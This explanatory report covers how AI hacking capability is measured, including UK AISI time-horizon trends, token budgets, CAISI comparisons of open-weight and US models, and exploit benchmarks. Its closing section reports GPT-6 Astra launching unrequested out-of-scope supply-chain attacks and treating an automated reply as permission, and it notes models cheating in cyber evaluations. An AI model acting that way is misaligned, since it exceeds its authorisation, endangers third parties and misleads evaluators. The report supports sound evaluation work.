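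The later estimate's use of the 80% horizon can't explain the difference, because UK AISI says its November estimate was eight months at both thresholds. The difference may come partly from how UK AISI obtained human completion times. The Trends Report chart relied on expert estimates, whereas by May 2026 UK AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks.

The estimates also cover different periods. The Trends Report chart starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the time since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This difference could explain most of the revision. If the horizon doubled every 12 months for 21 months, then every 4.7 months for the next 12, it would have doubled about 4.3 times in 33 months, or once every 7.7 months on average. Fitting only the last year instead of the whole period would then lower the estimate from about eight months to 4.7,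 even with no new models in the data.

A separate study found a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

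New models probably contributed to the UK revision too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later described rapid advances in frontier cyber capability up to February 2026. To separate the two causes, UK AISI would have to recalculate the doubling time over the shorter period using only the models it had in November, and it has not published that calculation. The two estimates therefore support the claim that progress has been faster since late 2024 than in 2023 and most of 2024, but they don't show that it sped up between November 2025 and February 2026.

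### How firm is the 4.7-month figure?

A trend line through a few models can depend heavily on one of them. To check this, UK AISI refitted the line with each model left out in turn. None of these fits included Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of 7.6 to 5.3 a year.

This range shows that no single model determines the result, but it is not a confidence interval. All the fits use the same tasks, human times and token limit, so an error in any of these would affect every fit.

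If the experts took twice as long as a typical attacker on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 3.2 doublings in 15 months. If the experts' times were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for long ones, the true growth would be only about 2.2 doublings, or one every 6.8 months.

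The times for long tasks are also the least certain. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and UK AISI timed only a few expert attempts at them. It warned that models might find other long tasks harder or easier than these six, so a larger set could lower or raise the estimated horizons.

### Two models above both trends

UK AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Projecting roughly from there, a doubling time of 4.7 months would give about 45 minutes in April 2026, and eight months would give about 29 minutes. UK AISI's actual trend line would be somewhat higher, because it considers Sonnet 4.5 to have been below the cyber frontier. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token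 limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time when UK AISI removed the limit.

These near-perfect scores also prevent UK AISI from saying how far above the trend the models are. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that it often fails, but the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. The suite was close to saturation, meaning it could no longer separate the strongest models.

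Even perfect results on six tasks don't prove that a model's 80% horizon is beyond 12 hours. A model that always solved 80% of all possible tasks of this length and never solved the other 20% would still get a perfect score on six randomly chosen tasks about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A perfect score would also be unsurprising for a model with a horizon of several days.

UK AISI estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew new samples of tasks and attempts from its results 1,000 times and repeated the fit on each. This works well when a model has both successes and failures. But if a model has never failed a long task, none of the new samples can contain such a failure, so the upper end of the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. The Decoder describes wide uncertainty bands for the two models on a chart whose scale runs from six minutes to four days.

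UK AISI left open whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and two models from the same month are not enough evidence to tell.

### The 2.5-million-token cap

A fixed token limit gives models from 2024 and 2026 the same amount of text to work with on each task. Otherwise, part of the rise in horizons could come from UK AISI giving newer models more tokens. The limit also causes some failures. UK AISI said that without it, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. If a model solves every task, a basic logistic fit has no finite answer, because a longer horizon always fits the data better.

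The cap also makes models look less capable than they are. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argued, based on work with Irregular, that testers need large token budgets to see the hacking ability of recent models. *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks in the narrow suite only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Agents tend to need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, so a cap first affects the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's time horizon.

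UK AISI found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around four hours. For the frontier as a whole, the same change raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

The fourteen-hour frontier figure is an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task. The two-hour figure looks low for models that solve every task of eight hours or more. It may come from the fitted trend rather than the best single model, or failures on shorter tasks may have pulled the curve down. UK AISI was able to calculate horizons at 50 million tokens despite its earlier statement, perhaps because a penalised fit still gives a finite number when a model almost never fails. But that number depends more on the penalty as failures become rarer.

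Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the token limit affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of capability. Among models from the past year, UK AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period and UK AISI did not publish a doubling time at the higher limit.

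Comparing models at equal budgets is therefore fair only for that budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of budgets. They say low-budget results also matter because they show what attackers with little money could do. In July 2026, UK AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit for a comparison using 70 of its 96 tasks, which it chose to match its older results. Only eight of the 70 were at expert level, and 43 were at the two easiest levels.

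### How independent is METR's trend?

UK AISI compared its estimate with METR's results on software engineering. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% time horizons for the best models from o1-preview onward. Including Mythos Preview reduced that to 4 months. Both figures are close to UK AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months.

METR's results are partly independent of UK AISI's because METR used different tasks and timed different people. A mistake in UK AISI's tasks or human times would not appear in METR's results, so the fast growth since late 2024 is unlikely to be an artifact of one test suite.

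In other ways the two trends are closely linked. UK AISI borrowed its method from METR, so both would share any flaw in using human time to measure difficulty. The two organizations tested many of the same models, and UK AISI chose similar periods for the two fits. Hacking also relies heavily on programming, so a model that gets better at writing code and recovering from errors will tend to improve on both sets of tasks. The agreement between the trends is good evidence that models can complete longer technical tasks on a computer, but weaker evidence about skills specific to hacking.

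Other researchers have estimated growth on hacking tasks directly. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) fitted five sets of tasks and found a doubling time of about five months over five years of model releases. It put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while UK AISI's chart put it at over an hour at about the same time. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed limitations of that work, including that models got a single attempt at each task.

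| Estimate | Tasks | Success threshold | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | From early 2023 in the published 50% chart | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | Five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
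| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| UK AISI's fit to METR's results | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimates that start in 2024 all give doubling times of about four to six months. Those that start earlier vary more. Estimates over longer periods generally show slower growth, but Peters's doesn't. The studies agree more closely on the rate of growth than on the length of task a model could complete at a given time, so one study's growth rate can't be applied to another's time horizon.

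### Does task length measure hacking ability?

Tasks that take humans longer aren't always harder for models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 71.4% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, even with up to 50 million tokens, yet it could solve all six of the longest tasks every time. If both results come from the same suite, the expert tasks it failed must take humans less than eight hours. Some short tasks may depend on an unusual insight, while some long ones consist of many familiar steps. UK AISI accepts that models struggle with some tasks that humans finish quickly and have little trouble with others that humans find hard, but it argues that human completion times are more objective than the other available measures of difficulty.

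That defence is reasonable for an average over many tasks, but less so for the few tasks that determine the newest models' horizons. UK AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A rising horizon therefore doesn't mean that each new model can do everything the last one could.

The horizon also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, hosted a track for AI agents at a public hacking competition with more than 8,000 registered human teams. Two AI teams entered a total of four agents. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade measured a 50% horizon against the times of the top 1% of human teams. These teams are probably faster than a typical professional, so the same AI performance would produce a shorter horizon than a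 comparison with professionals would. Using recorded competition times avoids guessing how long a task takes, but the teams were working under time pressure.

Critics also object to the kind of task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks, including collections of capture-the-flag tasks, ignore significant complexities of attacking systems in everyday use. UK AISI largely avoids this objection by saying that its suite covers only some of the skills a real attack needs. Its simulated networks come closer to a real attack, and one of them, The Last Ones, would take a human about 20 hours, longer than any task in the narrow suite. But UK AISI had only two of these networks in May, which it considered too few for estimating horizons.

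RAND, an American research organization, notes in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests of attack skills leave out how much AI helps defenders, so a doubling in the horizon doesn't mean that the danger has doubled. But RAND also found evidence that progress on these tasks has practical effects. Novices and technical users who had eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots found its harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult. RAND reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents.

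A high success rate can also include tasks that a model completed without using the skill being tested. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat successfully more often than older ones, cheating would account for part of the growth in time horizons.

The method may become less useful as models improve. In a note published by METR (2026), a researcher observes that comparisons with humans help predict performance on new tasks, but that many human-based benchmarks stop being useful once models get very good. The researcher adds that a single score is adequate when extra spending barely changes it, but that a measure must account for spending when the returns are high. The returns are high on UK AISI's tasks, so a horizon reported without its token budget is incomplete.

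### No newer doubling time

UK AISI's blog listed no new estimate of the doubling time between May and late October 2026. The finding about larger token budgets, published that summer, changed how the 4.7-month figure is interpreted but did not replace the figure.

On December 1, UK AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said it saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It said this after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a new simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is strong evidence that the models differ on that network, but results from one network can't show whether the doubling time is now two months or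 five.

To measure that, UK AISI would need many tasks that take experts well over 12 hours, and would have to time people doing them. Timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours of skilled work, even if they all finished.

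## CAISI's comparisons of open-weight models with the US frontier

Most of CAISI's published work on cyber capability compares Chinese models that were already publicly available with American models. These reports estimate how far Chinese developers trail the best American ones. They contain much less about how each new American model differs from its predecessor, which was the subject of the 2024 joint reports.

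CAISI's instructions explain this focus. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the first such evaluation. The main ones with cyber results are:

| Chinese models | Date | Cyber tests with published scores | American reference models |
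|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | CVE-Bench, Cybench | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench, Cybench | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | ExploitBench, The Last Ones | Leading models, unnamed |

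### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI first tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. It ran them on Cybench, the 40 competition tasks that US AISI had used in 2024, and on CVE-Bench, in which an agent attacks known vulnerabilities in web applications. In December CAISI republished the scores alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

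| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |

DeepSeek made most of its progress with the May update, which more than doubled R1's score on Cybench. V3.1 added only 4.5 points on Cybench, equivalent to less than two of 40 tasks, and almost nothing on CVE-Bench. The table has no error bars, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

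The best American score was at least 30 points above V3.1's on both benchmarks. On Cybench, though, only GPT-5 led by that much, and Opus 4 was about 7 points ahead. CAISI also found three cases in which GPT-5 had taken a Cybench answer from the internet. Comparing V3.1 with the best American model on each test slightly favours the American models, because a lucky score by any of them widens the gap.

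The American model gpt-oss, also open-weight, beat V3.1 on both tests. Kimi K2 Thinking then overtook gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but not on Cybench. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on V3.1, which fits its gain of 14 points on CVE-Bench and none on Cybench. CAISI gave no scores for an earlier Kimi model, so these results don't show how much Moonshot had improved on its own earlier models.

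### One scale for different tests

A percentage score depends on how hard the test is, so a model's 40% on Cybench can't be compared with another model's 40% on a harder benchmark. In 2026 CAISI began reporting a combined score that puts the models on one scale. It adapted the method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory assumes that each student has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

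CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the probability of success is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the result is 50%. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of success, as in the Elo ratings that chess players use. With ability A and difficulty D in these points, the odds are

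odds = 10^((A − D)/400)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, so it should succeed in 10 of every 11 attempts, or 91%. A 200-point advantage multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, about 3.2.

The same gain in points can mean a large or a small change in the success rate:

| Success rate before | After a gain of 200 points | After a gain of 400 points |
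|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

This is useful when older tests become too easy. If some models have attempted both Cybench and a harder benchmark, their results link the two sets of tasks. CAISI can then place a 2024 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they have few tasks in common. CAISI still uses old results from Cybench and CVE-Bench this way for its cyber scale.

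The method's weakness is that it reduces each model's ability to a single score. A model that is excellent at cryptography and poor at attacking browsers can get about the same score as one that is average at both, so the estimate is reliable only for a mix of tasks like the one CAISI used.

### Turning points into months

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published combined scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models. The scores give equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

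| Model | Combined score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

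CAISI also draws a straight trend line through the scores of the leading American models. A model's lag in months is its gap in points divided by the number of points the line rises each month. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro came out at about the same time, so if the line passed exactly through GPT-5.5, a gap of 460 points and a lag of eight months would mean a slope of 57.5 points a month. With the same gap, a slope of 40 points a month would give a lag of 11.5 months, and a slope of 80 would give a lag of under six months.

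The frontier probably didn't rise at a constant rate. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released less than three months before, so the frontier may have been rising by more than 80 points a month that spring. When progress accelerates, a straight line fitted to the whole period runs above the real scores in the middle. The line therefore reaches a mid-range score before any actual model did, which makes the lag look longer. The match with GPT-5 avoids this problem and also gives a lag of eight months, so CAISI's estimate doesn't depend entirely on the line.

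The lag also depends on which American models CAISI includes. Its chart for V4 Pro covers only publicly released models, which excludes Mythos Preview. That is suitable for comparing what ordinary users could get, but a government concerned about the best model, publicly available or not, would measure a larger gap.

The published interval for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month at 57.5 points a month. The choice of tests matters far more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

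### Objections to the benchmarks and the framing

CAISI attributed the difference between the two-month and eight-month gaps to tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one science benchmark, but it was well behind in abstract reasoning, in hacking and on CAISI's private software test. The eight-month figure therefore averages domains with very different gaps, and hacking makes up only a fifth of the weight.

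CAISI's published cyber result for V4 Pro came from CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from an Arizona State University platform. V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used the ability scale to estimate its full score. CAISI did not list a score for any older DeepSeek model on this benchmark, and V3.1's 40% on Cybench came from different tasks, so the May results don't show how much V4 Pro improved on V3.1 at hacking.

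An evaluator that chooses its own tests can favour its own country's models, even without meaning to, and outsiders can't check results on tasks they can't see. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them by their results. This rules out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it doesn't show that the original selection was balanced. One of CAISI's charts groups together benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, but the combined score uses the whole set, so the chart did not affect the eight-month estimate.

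The objection about secrecy is weaker for hacking tests than for software engineering tests. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, and Cybench, CVE-Bench and ExploitBench are public too. Other researchers can repeat those tests, although models are more likely to have seen public tasks in training.

The 2025 evaluation also drew criticism for how it was presented. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford objected that CAISI had found no malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. He presented his conclusions about CAISI's motives as personal opinion. His objection is relevant to whether the models are dangerous to use, but it doesn't affect the hacking scores, which measure whether a model can attack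 other systems.

Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" was also about to become outdated. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the evaluation left out V3.2, which DeepSeek had released the same week. CAISI could hardly have tested it in time. Any report on released models has this problem, and it affects a claim about a developer, such as Lutnick's, sooner than a claim about a named model.

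### GLM-5.2 and the steps of an exploit

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, CAISI judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released. CAISI fitted a separate ability scale to the cyber results and found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released in February, which put it about four months behind. Across all domains, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of closer to six months.

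For this report CAISI added ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The patch shows where the flaw is, so the benchmark measures how well the agent can build an attack rather than how well it can find the flaw.

ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for progress on each vulnerability. An agent earns early flags by reaching the flawed code and making the program crash. It earns later ones by reading and writing memory that should be off limits, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running code of its own choosing. This last stage, arbitrary code execution, is the most serious because an attacker can use it to take over the target. The score is the percentage of available flags the agent captured.

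| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 came last on both tests. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and slightly behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, while Opus 4.8 trailed both on each test. A scale with one ability score per model can't represent this change in order, so whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 ranks higher depends largely on which test has more influence on the fit.

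These detailed scores don't include Opus 4.6, the model CAISI considered closest to GLM-5.2. In the May evaluation, Opus 4.6 scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, about 7 points above GLM-5.2. CAISI's description of the two as "similar" is therefore based on the combined scale, and the American model may still have a modest lead. CAISI published no cyber scores for an earlier GLM model, so the report doesn't measure Z.ai's own progress.

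The error margins in the table are standard errors, and those for ExploitBench are probably too small for judging how the models would do on other vulnerabilities. They match what a tester would get by treating about 2,000 flags as independent results, for example from three runs on each of 41 vulnerabilities with 16 flags per run. But the flags are closely linked, because an agent that can't trigger a vulnerability will miss nearly all the later flags, so the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 2,000. GLM-5.2's deficit of 17 points or more is still large, but a difference of two or three points between models means little.

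CAISI's budgets may have reduced the measured gap between the models. Each attempt at a CTF-Archive task could use one million weighted tokens, which count output in full but discount the text the model reads. Each ExploitBench attempt ended after 300 messages. UK AISI had found that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so higher limits might have helped GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview more than GLM-5.2.

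CAISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, so the scores may overstate what the public can get those models to do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused in a separate safeguards test on ten ExploitBench tasks. For an attacker who can't get past the American safeguards, the practical gap would be smaller than the gap in scores.

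### Kimi K3 between launch and download

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights, the files needed to run it independently, by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly by CAISI and its British counterpart on July 23, placed K3 above GLM-5.2 and significantly below the leading American models on both tests.

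| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The American column averages the scores of models that the institutes did not name. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave their ExploitBench average as 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 57.2% for Mythos Preview, then the highest score in its table. The unnamed models were probably newer, but without their names outsiders can't calculate how old the US models that K3 failed to match were.

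GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two reports, although the model had not changed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the new score as 24.4%, three points above the result in CAISI's solo report. The institutes did not explain the increase. K3 led GLM-5.2 by about 8 points, which is more than that increase, and also got further on the simulated network, so it was probably better at hacking.

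If all 16 flags are available for every vulnerability, the percentages correspond to an average of about five flags for K3, four for GLM-5.2 and 12 for the leading American models. K3 thus got further than GLM-5.2 through the early and middle stages of an attack, but it never completed one. That failure at the last stage is the clearest result in the assessment. K3 succeeded on none of its 41 tries, while the American models succeeded on nearly half. A model with a true success rate of 7% would score zero on 41 independent tries only about 5% of the time.

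#### One success on the network

K3 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The strongest publicly released American models had finished the network in six and seven of ten attempts. By July, four such models had finished it at least once.

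K3's average of 17 steps includes the one completed attempt; the other nine averaged about 15. In April, UK AISI reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, with no completions, on the same network and with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, which suggests K3 was roughly five months behind. The comparison is rough because it relies on only ten attempts and the steps vary in difficulty.

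#### An overall score from one benchmark

The institutes also scored K3 on CAISI's combined cyber scale, but they based the score on ExploitBench alone and left out the result from The Last Ones. They said that the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and run that model on its own servers, but it presumably could not do the same with K3 because K3's weights were not yet public.

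K3's score has a wider interval than the other models' scores because it came from fewer tasks in fewer areas of hacking. The interval reflects the small number of tasks, but it can't fully reflect the risk that K3 is unusually weak or strong at exploiting browser engines. Relative performance can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by 16 points on ExploitBench but led it by 5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. K3's place on the chart is therefore best read as an estimate of its skill at exploit development.

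#### Why was K3 weak at exploits?

K3 had done well on general benchmarks, and The Decoder suggested that its training might explain the contrast. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training a model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of hacking at that level for another model to learn from.

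This explanation is possible, but the scores would show the same pattern if the developer had simply done little security training. GLM-5.2 also failed to reach arbitrary code execution on any task, so the weakness was not specific to K3.

Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said it would test K3 more fully once the weights were public.

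### The British estimate of four to seven months

UK AISI published its own estimate that July, shortly before the K3 assessment. It found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI ran open and closed models on the same tasks and looked for the closed model with the most similar results, without using a trend line or a combined scale.

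| Open-weight model | Closest on 70 narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, about 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, about 7 months older |

UK AISI and CAISI used different tasks and methods, but both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, so a lag of about four months on self-contained hacking tasks is fairly well supported. The match also held when UK AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit to 50 million tokens, so it doesn't seem to result from the easier task selection or the low token budget.

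The British estimate that V4 Pro lags by five months is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight, because CAISI's covers five domains. But five months may understate the lag. Import AI (2026) placed V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about eight months older than V4 Pro. When an open model falls between two closed ones, a tester has to choose which one to match it with, and that choice can change the estimated lag by months.

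The longer lag on simulated networks is less certain. UK AISI called this evidence weaker because it had only a few networks. It also said that an agent may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, so a single obstacle could account for the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag.

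UK AISI described the gap as narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It had not published those earlier tests in detail, the 2026 figure is based on two models, and the ranges overlap. The narrowing is plausible, but a single strong release such as GLM-5.2 could produce it without a lasting change in how quickly open developers catch up.

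At advertised prices, an attempt on The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only where repeated tries eventually succeed, and V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on this network.

A lag in months also compares a model with an earlier frontier. GLM-5.2 appeared in June with roughly the ability that the frontier had in February. By June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had raised the frontier sharply, so a four-month lag coincided with a very large gap in ability. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match that jump as quickly.

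In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the American estimate that the model is around four months behind the US frontier.

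Four months before August was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, which is consistent with a four-month lag. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

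## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026. OpenAI published some of the findings that day in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope without being asked to. UK AISI's earlier cyber reports had measured how well models attacked when told to.

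UK AISI published its own account on September 28. Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The increase could mean Astra was better at hacking, more inclined to go out of bounds, or both.

### A test of unrequested attacks

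Between July 25 and 28, 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges with live internet access, and in ten runs the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. OpenAI (2026) attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Sol and notes that the instructions had not said how the agents could use the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI knew of no resulting harm but had begun building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

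UK AISI tested Astra in a full simulation, where other language models wrote the responses to all its commands, so it could not reach any real system. Each run placed Astra in a difficult hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. UK AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests.

UK AISI then counted the runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other systems depend on) against a target outside the exercise. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so a higher count means the model did more that it wasn't asked to do, whereas a higher score on a capture-the-flag test means it did more of what the tester asked.

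In a subset of runs especially likely to lead to out-of-scope behaviour, Astra's written reasoning always addressed what was in scope. Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

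### 12% or 29%?

The system card gives a different figure for Astra, 60 of 499 (12%). The card calls these "samples", meaning separate runs, though some accounts describe them as 499 challenges. Neither the card nor Help Net Security's report explains why one figure is 12% and the other 29.2%.

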